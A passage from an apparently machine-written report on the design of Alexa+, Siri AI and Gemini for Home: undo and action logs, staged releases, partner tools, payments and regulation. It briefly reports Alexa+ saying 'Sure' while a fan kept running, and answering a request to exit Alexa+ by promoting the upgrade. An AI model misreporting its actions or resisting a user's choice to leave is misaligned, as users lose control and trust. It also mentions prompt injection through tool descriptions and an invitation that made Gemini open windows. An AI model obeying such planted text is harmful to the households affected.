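On Android, apps stay disconnected from Gemini until users choose to connect them. The EFF likes this default but finds the settings hard to follow. Two important permissions are also all-or-nothing. Device Assistance lets Gemini read notifications, but Gemini needs it even to set a timer, so the EFF expects that most people have it on. The other permission lets Gemini use what is on the screen, and users cannot turn it off for individual apps. Signal does not connect to Gemini, but Gemini may still see Signal messages in notifications or on the screen if the owner allows these features.

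Bundling permissions makes them less useful, because people who only want a kitchen timer also have to give access to their notifications. The EFF has asked Google to let users turn off both features for individual apps.

### Undoing actions and keeping a record

If an action is easy to reverse, the assistant can often carry it out at once and let the user correct it. This avoids interrupting the user to ask for confirmation, and the user judges a real result instead of a description. If the assistant turns off the wrong lamp, someone can switch it back on in two seconds, and they only have to do so after a mistake.

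Undo lowers the loss in the decision rule, but only when someone notices the error. Suppose that a customer can cancel a wrong $40 order with 50 cents' worth of effort, and that 95% of customers notice in time. The average loss from a wrong order is then

0.95 × $0.50 + 0.05 × $40 ≈ $2.48

This is just below the $2.78 at which asking becomes worthwhile, so the assistant could order first and offer a cancel button. If only 80% noticed in time, the average loss would be $8.40, and the assistant should ask first. These numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones, but they show why a clear notice after a purchase can prevent much of the loss that asking first would prevent.

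It is hard to decide which actions count as reversible. Zhang and colleagues began with three categories, from instantly reversible to irreversible without outside help, but the experts in their workshops found these too simple. Some messaging apps let the sender withdraw a message only within a short period, such as two minutes. A customer can cancel an order before the shop sends it, but has to return the goods after that. Even a successful reversal may leave traces, such as a confirmation email or a record of the edit. When annotators later classified recorded tasks by reversibility, the first two agreed only 55.5% of the time.

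Designers can make some actions easier to undo. An app can keep a deleted photo in a deleted-items folder for a few weeks, which removes most of the danger from a mistaken "delete". An assistant can hold a message for ten seconds before sending it, so that the user has time to cancel it, but this does little against a false activation because people who do not know that the assistant is listening have no reason to stop it. Sensitive messages still need a confirmation, because the user cannot take back a message that the recipient has already read.

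Users cannot undo an action they never find out about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a phone to turn off a garden watering system remotely. If the command fails, they may not know until an unusually high water bill arrives. The owner of the bathroom fan had a similar problem when Alexa+ said "Sure" but left the fan running. A good action log, or audit trail, would therefore store the state the device reports as well as the assistant's reply. It could also help prevent some errors. If someone says "order more coffee" twice within a minute, the log would show that the first order went through, and the assistant could ask whether the customer wants a second bag.

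An action log would be most valuable after a task with several steps. If an assistant books a table, fails to send the invitations and then stops, the user needs to know which steps it completed. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer asked how Siri AI handles partly completed tasks and whether it provides a record that an app can show to the user. An Apple engineer suggested asking in another part of the forum, so both questions remain unanswered in the thread.

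According to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*, Siri keeps a conversation history that syncs across the owner's devices through iCloud, and the owner can keep it forever, for one year or for 30 days. A conversation history is a weaker safeguard than an action log, because the assistant may have said it did something that never happened. It also contains much more private material. Tom's Guide warns that health questions and draft messages build up into a detailed picture of a person's habits, and recommends automatic deletion.

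An action log can be much shorter and doesn't need to record anyone's conversation. An entry such as "Front door unlocked by voice, 2:05 pm" is enough to alert an owner who was at work. Even such a log could help a former partner who still has access to the account track the victim's movements. But it could also be the victim's only evidence that someone has been opening the door. Deleting the log after 30 days would protect the victim's privacy but could destroy that evidence.

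## How Amazon, Apple and Google widened what their assistants can do

Once a company has built a new function for its assistant, it has to decide who gets it and when. It can hold the function back until it works well enough, which spares users its faults but denies them its benefits. It can release the function in stages, starting with a few users, places or devices. It can accept tools only from partners it has approved. Or it can replace the old product, so that customers get the new one whether or not they asked for it.

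Companies often combine these choices. Amazon has used a version of all four for Alexa+.

### What a staged release can catch

Suppose a company first releases a feature to 10,000 homes, each of which makes 20 requests a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests will occur about twice a day, so engineers can probably find it within a week. If the company had started with 10 million homes, the same fault would have occurred about 2,000 times on the first day.

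A fault that occurs once in 100 million requests has only about a 6% chance of appearing in the small group within a month. The company will probably miss it and widen access to 10 million homes, where it will occur about twice a day. These numbers are invented, but they show why a staged release is better at catching common faults, such as a fan that won't switch off, than a rare chain of errors like the one in Portland.

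The first users also tend to be keen on new technology and to own recent devices. A grandmother who phones her family through Siri is unlikely to be among them, although a wrong call at night may harm her more than it would harm them. A small release reveals little about criminals, because they have little reason to study a product that few people own.

Limiting the number of partners limits the number of tools. Adding one tool to an assistant that has 50 creates about 32.5 million more possible chains of five calls, so it makes sense to check each tool carefully before connecting it.

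Replacing the old assistant lets a company maintain one system and give every customer the same fixes. But customers can't switch back if the new assistant lacks a feature they rely on, such as opening the blinds by voice.

### How Amazon released Alexa+

Amazon announced an Alexa based on generative AI in September 2023 and hoped to release a test version by early 2024, according to Fortune (2025). It missed that date by about a year because the software was not ready. Some early testers thought the new Alexa was worse than ChatGPT, and others said it was long-winded. Amazon also had to adapt software that fetched prewritten replies from a database so that it could work with a model that writes its own.

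Internal documents obtained by Fortune (2024) mention at least three dates in 2024 when Amazon planned to present the new Alexa. Amazon missed all of them, the last on 14 November. Its executives discussed the upgrade only in general terms at the time, so most of this explanation comes from leaks and reporters' sources.

Slow responses caused some of the later delay, Fortune (2025) reported the following July. Speed matters more for a speaker than for a chatbot, because someone in a dark hallway wants the light on at once. A model that must read tool descriptions, write a call and wait for the result usually takes longer than a program that matches a phrase to an intent.

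Amazon presented Alexa+ in February 2025 and opened early access on 31 March. Android Authority reports that the first eligible customers included owners of four Echo Show models, all of which have screens. A screen lets the user spot a wrong name or address before agreeing to an action, though Amazon may have had other reasons for starting with these models.

Some of the functions that Amazon had demonstrated in February were missing. 9to5Mac quotes a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that some would take another two months and others longer. Android Authority's summary of the same report explains that they did not meet Amazon's standards for public release. They included:

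- ordering a takeaway from Grubhub in conversation
- recognising family members by sight and reminding them of their chores
- suggesting gift ideas and then ordering them on Amazon

Two of these functions spend money, and the third depends on identifying who is in the room. Holding them back seems sensible, although the published accounts do not explain the standards. Amazon may have worried about wrong orders, or the functions may just have been slow.

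Conversational ordering took a year to arrive on Alexa+. PYMNTS's *Amazon’s Alexa+ Adds Conversational Uber Eats and Grubhub Ordering* covers its release on 31 March 2026, which let customers change an item or a quantity during an order.

Partner services also came slowly. Amazon had advertised an assistant that worked with tens of thousands of services and devices, but in late 2025 Consumer Reports found six services that customers could use in the Alexa+ Store, including OpenTable, Uber and Ticketmaster. Many more were listed as "coming soon". Most of the tens of thousands are presumably lamps, plugs and other devices.

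Access to the assistant widened much faster. Millions of people had it by July 2025 and tens of millions by the end of early access in the United States, according to Amazon (2026). On 4 February 2026 the company opened it to all American customers. People without Prime could also try a free text version with a usage limit.

Amazon then offered early access abroad. Amazon (2026) lists eleven countries in early access by the end of October, including Britain, India and Japan, with more than ten others planned for 2027. Early access lasted less than seven months in Canada, compared with ten in the United States.

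Amazon is also releasing Alexa+ functions in stages. In Japan, customers could talk to Alexa+ and control their homes from the start, while restaurant bookings, food delivery and tickets are due later. This order fits the risks, since a household can usually correct a mistake with a lamp at once but may have to pay for a mistaken food order.

### The microwave and the automatic upgrade

Early users sometimes lost functions they already had. In *Alexa Plus Warning (August 2025)*, JDRoberts (2025) describes a friend who set up a new Echo Show and accepted Alexa+. Within minutes her other Echo devices had switched too, and several appliances she had bought because they worked with Alexa stopped responding. When she tried to use her Toshiba microwave, Alexa said it couldn't control microwaves directly and offered to set a timer instead. An Amazon specialist took about 20 minutes to remove Alexa+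 from her account.

This is one forum member's account of someone else's kitchen, and Amazon has improved its device support since, but it illustrates a general problem with replacing an assistant. The old Alexa had an intent for the microwave, with its own tested code. The new one apparently had no tool that did the same job, and a more capable language model could not make up for the missing tool.

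In the same discussion, another member asked whether anyone else's Echo Dot was rejecting the correct voice code for an August lock while the phone app accepted it. Refusing to open is the safer way for a lock to fail, though it can leave someone stuck outside.

Until January 2026, customers had mostly chosen Alexa+ or received it with a new device. Amazon then began switching Prime members to it automatically. In a notice on their devices, quoted by Vice (2026), Amazon told them that the upgrade "won't require any action from you" and that they could switch back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

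Ticong's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (2026) reports that Reddit users objected mainly to not being given a choice about the upgrade. Many noticed the switch only when Alexa sounded different. Some liked the new version, while others found it slow or bad at simple music requests. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* mentions a complaint that Alexa+ couldn't read Kindle books aloud, which matters more to blind customers than to most.

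The command for going back did not work for everyone. A few people in Ticong's Reddit threads said Alexa responded to it by explaining the benefits of the upgrade. The model treated a command as a topic of conversation, which is a typical failure of open-ended tool use. A company should handle such a command with a fixed rule, so that it works even when the model misunderstands everything else.

According to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, when a customer's Alexa+ benefits end, the device returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode turned on, so it may pick up conversation not meant for it. Customers who don't want this have to turn the mode off separately.

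The automatic switch is the hardest part of Amazon's release to defend. The company was still calling the product early access, and it could have asked each household before switching it over. Someone who has taught a parent with dementia which words turn on the lights has good reason to decline. Amazon did let most people switch back, which limited the harm.

### Letting other companies add tools

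On 23 July 2026 Amazon announced new ways for outside companies to connect to Alexa+. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) lists Lyft, Priceline, Virgin Atlantic and others as the first to start building with Alexa+'s support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants find and use outside tools.

A company that uses MCP runs a server that lists its tools, such as "search hotels" and "book a room", with a description of each. Amazon's *Build for Alexa+* says that Amazon's software inspects this server, generates the "add-on" that connects it to Alexa+, and writes tests. When a customer makes a request, the model in Alexa+ determines when and how to call each tool, and Alexa+ turns the result from the server into an answer. Priceline therefore controls what its booking tool does but not when Alexa+ uses it.

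The tools are open only to selected partners and were still in preview in July, so Amazon is staging the release for companies as well as customers. Partners must follow Amazon's *Policy Requirements*, which set some useful limits. Amazon rejects an add-on if a tool asks for details unrelated to its stated purpose. A hotel service, for example, should not have a field for the customer's medical history. Add-ons also may not target children or collect their data, although children can presumably still talk to add-ons meant for adults.

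Amazon's partner rules cover hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, only in the section on add-ons with user-generated content, such as social networks. But a hotel's description of itself could also contain hidden instructions, and it reaches the model when someone asks for a room. Amazon may well filter such text itself, as Google does with emails, but the partner rules do not require a hotel service to do so.

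Alexa+ may also suggest companies that customers never named, a feature Amazon calls "Natural Discovery". If someone complains about a broken washing machine, Alexa+ might suggest a repairer through Thumbtack. This helps people who have never heard of Thumbtack, but it also gives Amazon considerable influence over which businesses get the work. Customers also find it harder to compare alternatives when they hear a suggestion than when they see a page of search results.

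Device makers get a separate toolkit. They can upload a product's documentation or describe its functions in ordinary language, and the toolkit generates most of the connection within hours. In Amazon's example, a parent says that a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but the label allows only a cold wash. Alexa+ then picks one of the washing machine's 30 cycles and adds an extra rinse and a low spin.

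This could prevent another case like the Toshiba microwave, because makers can connect unusual functions without waiting for Amazon to write an intent. But the generated description is a new source of error. If it confuses two cycles, Alexa+ may interpret the parent's request correctly and still run the cycle that shrinks the shirt. A similar mistake with a lock would be more serious, and Yale Home is among the first brands to use the toolkit.

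Amazon says that customers who upgrade to Alexa+ use their smart homes nearly 50% more in the first month and use connected services six times as much. These figures suggest that people value the wider access, but Amazon does not define what it counts as engagement. Customers who repeat a request because the assistant failed to carry it out might count as more engaged. People also often use a new product more in the first month than they do later.

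### Paying through Alexa+

In its July announcement, Amazon also said partners could take payment through Amazon Wallet, which uses the cards already saved in a customer's Amazon account. Atom Tickets, Fandango, Priceline and Taskrabbit were among those planning to use it by the end of the year.

Amazon's checkout guide for developers, last updated in August 2026, describes how a purchase works:

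1. The customer says something like "Book this hotel", or taps a button on the screen.
2. Alexa+ opens a checkout session with the partner's server, which works out the price, the tax and any delivery charge.
3. Alexa+ handles the voice PIN, the choice of card and the confirmation.
4. Alexa+ sends the partner an encrypted token for the card, or a reference to a card that the partner already has on file. It never sends the full card number.
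5. The partner takes the payment and completes the order.

Amazon does not let partners build their own card form or PIN prompt. This is a good arrangement because a careless partner cannot leave out the confirmation, and customers hear the same type of question whoever is selling. But a weakness in Amazon's question would affect every partner at once.

If the connection fails just after a purchase, Alexa+ may send the final request again, and a server that doesn't check for repeats would charge the customer twice. To prevent this, Alexa+ attaches a unique key to the request. The guide requires partners to store the key and the result for at least 24 hours and, if the same request arrives again, to return the earlier result without charging the customer again.

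This protects against duplicate orders when software resends a request, but probably not when a customer repeats one. If a customer says "order more coffee" twice, Alexa+ would most likely open a new session with a new key for the second request, and both orders would look genuine.

Amazon's rules for shopping add-ons require a spoken confirmation, a four-digit voice code and a written confirmation for any purchase over $100. Under this rule, the six-year-old would have needed the code to buy her $160 dollhouse but not a $90 toy. The checkout guide mentions the code without a minimum price, so Amazon may ask for it more often than the rules require.

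A threshold on single purchases still lets a child make any number of smaller ones, as Amazon's $20 password rule for in-app charges did in 2012.

The rules for financial services are stricter. Add-ons must require a PIN for sensitive functions, confirm every transaction both by voice and in writing, and block new payees. The last rule helps protect against hidden instructions, because an attacker who takes over the conversation cannot use an add-on that follows it to send money to an account the customer has never paid before.

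Responsibility for a bad purchase is less clear. Customers with questions about something they bought from an outside service have to contact that company, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. This makes sense if, for example, a hotel loses a booking. But if Alexa+ chose the wrong dates, the customer has to explain the assistant's mistake to the hotel, which may reasonably reply that it received a valid order.

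### Why Siri took two more years

Apple announced its new Siri in June 2024, postponed it in March 2025 and released it in September 2026. Apple says it postponed the release because the first version was not good enough. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, described two designs in an interview for *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025).

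Federighi said that Apple had a first version working before the June 2024 announcement and expected to release it by December, or by the following spring at the latest. Engineers spent months improving its searches and getting it to work with more app actions, but concluded that the design itself limited the quality they could reach. In spring 2025 Apple moved to a second design, which it had been developing alongside the first and which used one architecture for all of Siri.

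Federighi's account is plausible because the promised functions were hard to build. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog *Daring Fireball*, illustrated this with Apple's example of asking when Mom's flight lands. Siri has to find the email about this week's trip, not one from 2019, and then look up the flight. A mistake at any step may mean that someone reaches the airport three hours late. A version that succeeded in most tests could still have been too unreliable to release.

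Apple's executives have described the rebuilding of Siri differently. Federighi said in June 2025 that the second design was not a fresh start and that the first made up about half of it. A year later, Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri, said that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Apple's plans may have changed in between, or Rockwell may have been describing more of the product than Federighi was. Shareholders suing Apple dispute how much of the first version ever worked.

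Outsiders have suggested other reasons for the delay. Willison guessed that security was behind it, and Ulanoff suspected a conflict between useful AI and Apple's promises about privacy. Both said they were guessing.

There is no direct evidence that either was right about the March decision. Apple clearly took hidden instructions seriously by June 2026, when it explained to developers how Siri decides which actions need confirmation, but that doesn't show what worried it 15 months earlier. But Apple's account doesn't rule security out. "Quality" could include resistance to attacks, and a company would probably rather say it has high standards than say it has a security problem nobody knows how to solve.

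A third explanation is that mistakes in some apps can do serious harm. iClarified's *Everyone Missed the Biggest Disappointment of Apple's Siri Delay [Gurman]* (2025) summarises an August 2025 Bloomberg report that Apple's engineers were struggling with accuracy and worried about failures in banking and health apps. Apple was reportedly considering tight limits on what Siri could do in such apps, or leaving them out at launch. It was testing Siri with apps such as Uber, WhatsApp and YouTube.

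Bloomberg seems to have had sources inside Apple, so its report is better evidence than a guess. But it came out five months after the delay, so it explains Apple's caution about the next release better than it explains the original decision. It also fits Apple's own account, because an assistant too inaccurate for a bank has a quality problem.

The quality of the available models may have mattered too. Scientific American cites reports that Apple's largest Siri model derives from a version of Google's Gemini, for which Apple pays about $1 billion a year. Since it pays a rival that much, Apple probably did not think its own models were good enough. If so, it spent part of the two years waiting for a better model or negotiating for one.

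Apple was almost certainly right to delay the new Siri if it worked as badly as Federighi implied. Its mistake was to announce and then advertise the new version before finding out how well it worked. Amazon also missed its dates, but customers had not bought phones because of them. Federighi said in 2025 that Apple would not give another date until the new version was ready for people to try. Apple kept to this more closely with Siri AI, which it showed in June 2026 and released three months later.

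The delay also pushed back Apple's planned smart display by a year, according to iClarified, because the device relied on the new voice control. When Alexa+ opened to every American customer in February 2026, AppleInsider noted that the new Siri was still unavailable. For someone who cannot use a touchscreen, the delay meant two more years without a good way to work inside apps by voice.

### Why iPhones in the European Union don't have it

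Siri AI supports French but is not available on iPhones in France. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a European Union competition law for the largest digital platforms. According to Scientific American, Apple argues that the law would force it to give rival AI assistants the same deep access to people's data as Siri AI has, and that a rival might not protect the data as well.

The Act requires Apple to let other companies' services work with the same operating system features that Apple's own services use, free of charge. It does not ban Siri AI, so Apple could release it and open the same features to rivals, but has chosen to do neither on iPhones and iPads. The requirement applies to operating systems designated by the European Commission, including the iPhone's and iPad's but not the Mac's, which probably explains why Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac.

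Apple has a point about the danger. Any assistant that reads a whole inbox and can send messages meets Willison's conditions for data theft, and a careless company with that much access could do great harm. A user might grant that access with one tap and forget about it, and friends whose messages are on the phone would not be asked.

But the same conditions apply to Siri AI. When Apple made this argument in June 2026, no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in public use, so there was little reason to assume it was safer than a rival. The Act also allows Apple to take measures to protect its system's integrity if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and Apple justifies them. Apple would therefore have to explain why no such measure would be enough.

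The iPhone can control a rival assistant's actions more easily than what it does with the data it reads. If a rival tried to delete photos, the operating system could ask the user first, as it does with Siri, whichever model chose the action. But once a rival has copied someone's messages to its own servers, the iPhone cannot stop it from keeping them. Apple's argument is therefore much stronger for access to messages and email than for switching on a lamp or starting a timer, and it would be more convincing if Apple had offered Europeans the harmless functions first.

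Apple also has a commercial reason to resist. If Viticci is right that Siri AI's main advantage is its integration with the phone, giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same integration would help them compete with it. The security argument may be sincere and partly correct, but Apple would have a motive to make it either way.

At the end of October 2026, Europeans were still waiting for Siri AI on their phones. They were safe from any faults it might have there, but they also had no rival assistant with equal access. The delay in China had a different cause, as Apple was waiting for regulators' approval.

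### Google's one-way switch

Unlike Amazon, Google lets each household decide when to move from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home, but the switch covers the whole account and households cannot reverse it. The choice lasts only until 2 August 2027, when Google will shut down the old Assistant on home devices, so early access is the first stage of a full replacement.

A long changeover lets cautious owners wait while others find the faults, and the date gives them time to prepare. Google's older speakers can also make the switch, so few people should have to buy new hardware.

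Google's decision to make the switch permanent is harder to justify. Because the whole account moves at once, a family cannot try Gemini in the living room while keeping the old Assistant beside the bed of someone who depends on it. If an important command stops working, as it did with the Toshiba microwave on Alexa+, the family cannot switch back the way Alexa+ users can with "exit Alexa+". Google presumably wants to avoid maintaining two systems in one home, but it has to maintain both until August 2027 anyway.

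Gemini for Home still had noticeable faults a year after its release. On 30 October 2026 Google began rolling out a large smart-home update to fix them. Diaz (2026), in *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini*, described the assistant as "struggling recently", which fits earlier complaints that it felt slower than the Assistant it replaced. One update does not establish that Gemini for Home is now reliable. The old Assistant will keep working until August 2027, so people who need dependable voice control have good reason to wait.

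Gemini also shows why security, as well as faulty answers, should be addressed before a company forces users to switch assistants. In 2025, an invitation from a stranger was enough to make a Gemini-powered assistant open someone's windows. Google has since fixed that attack and others, but each household that switches adds another home where the next attack could work. The concern is minor for a home with only lamps and a kitchen timer, but a household with motorised windows or a connected boiler has reason to check which devices the assistant needs.

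### Comparing the three

| | Alexa+ | Siri AI | Gemini for Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of access | Shopping, bookings, home devices, websites, and the emails or documents that customers share | Messages, Mail, Calendar, Photos, the screen and connected apps | Mainly home devices, timers and general questions |
| Who may add tools | Selected partners, under Amazon's rules | App developers, under Apple's rules | Makers of devices that work with Google Home |
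| Order of release | Early access in March 2025, automatic upgrades in January 2026, all US customers in February 2026, other countries in stages | Announced in June 2024, postponed in March 2025, released as a beta in September 2026 without China or EU iPhones | Early access from autumn 2025; the old Assistant ends in August 2027 |
| Default settings | Amazon switches many Prime members over; they can go back | Siri can read an app unless the owner excludes it | Off until the household switches; then permanent |
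| What the choice cost | Missed dates, lost device functions, complaints about consent | A two-year wait, a $250 million settlement, no Siri AI on EU iPhones | Complaints about speed and faults, and no way back for owners |

Amazon and Apple have been careful about different things. Amazon controls payments tightly but moved people to a new assistant without asking them. Apple made people wait for Siri AI and at first required them to join a list. It then gave the assistant access to most of the phone, but did not add a simple switch for excluding apps until six weeks later. Google asks people before moving them to its new assistant but gives them the least choice afterwards. A cautious company could combine the best of these approaches by asking people first, letting them switch back, and starting with actions that are easy to reverse.

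The comparison does not show which company's choices made people safer. An Echo owner who orders groceries and an iPhone owner who searches old messages are exposed to different mistakes, so even accurate failure rates would not show which company had been more careful. None of the three companies publishes such rates. The number of complaints on Reddit is a poor substitute, because Alexa+ has far more users than Siri AI.

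Some of Siri AI's apparent advantage over Alexa+ may also come from its later release rather than from Apple's two extra years of work. David Pogue, who had found Alexa+ an embarrassment, was delighted with Siri AI in September 2026. But language models improved a great deal between the first releases of the two assistants, and Apple could use the newer models from the start.
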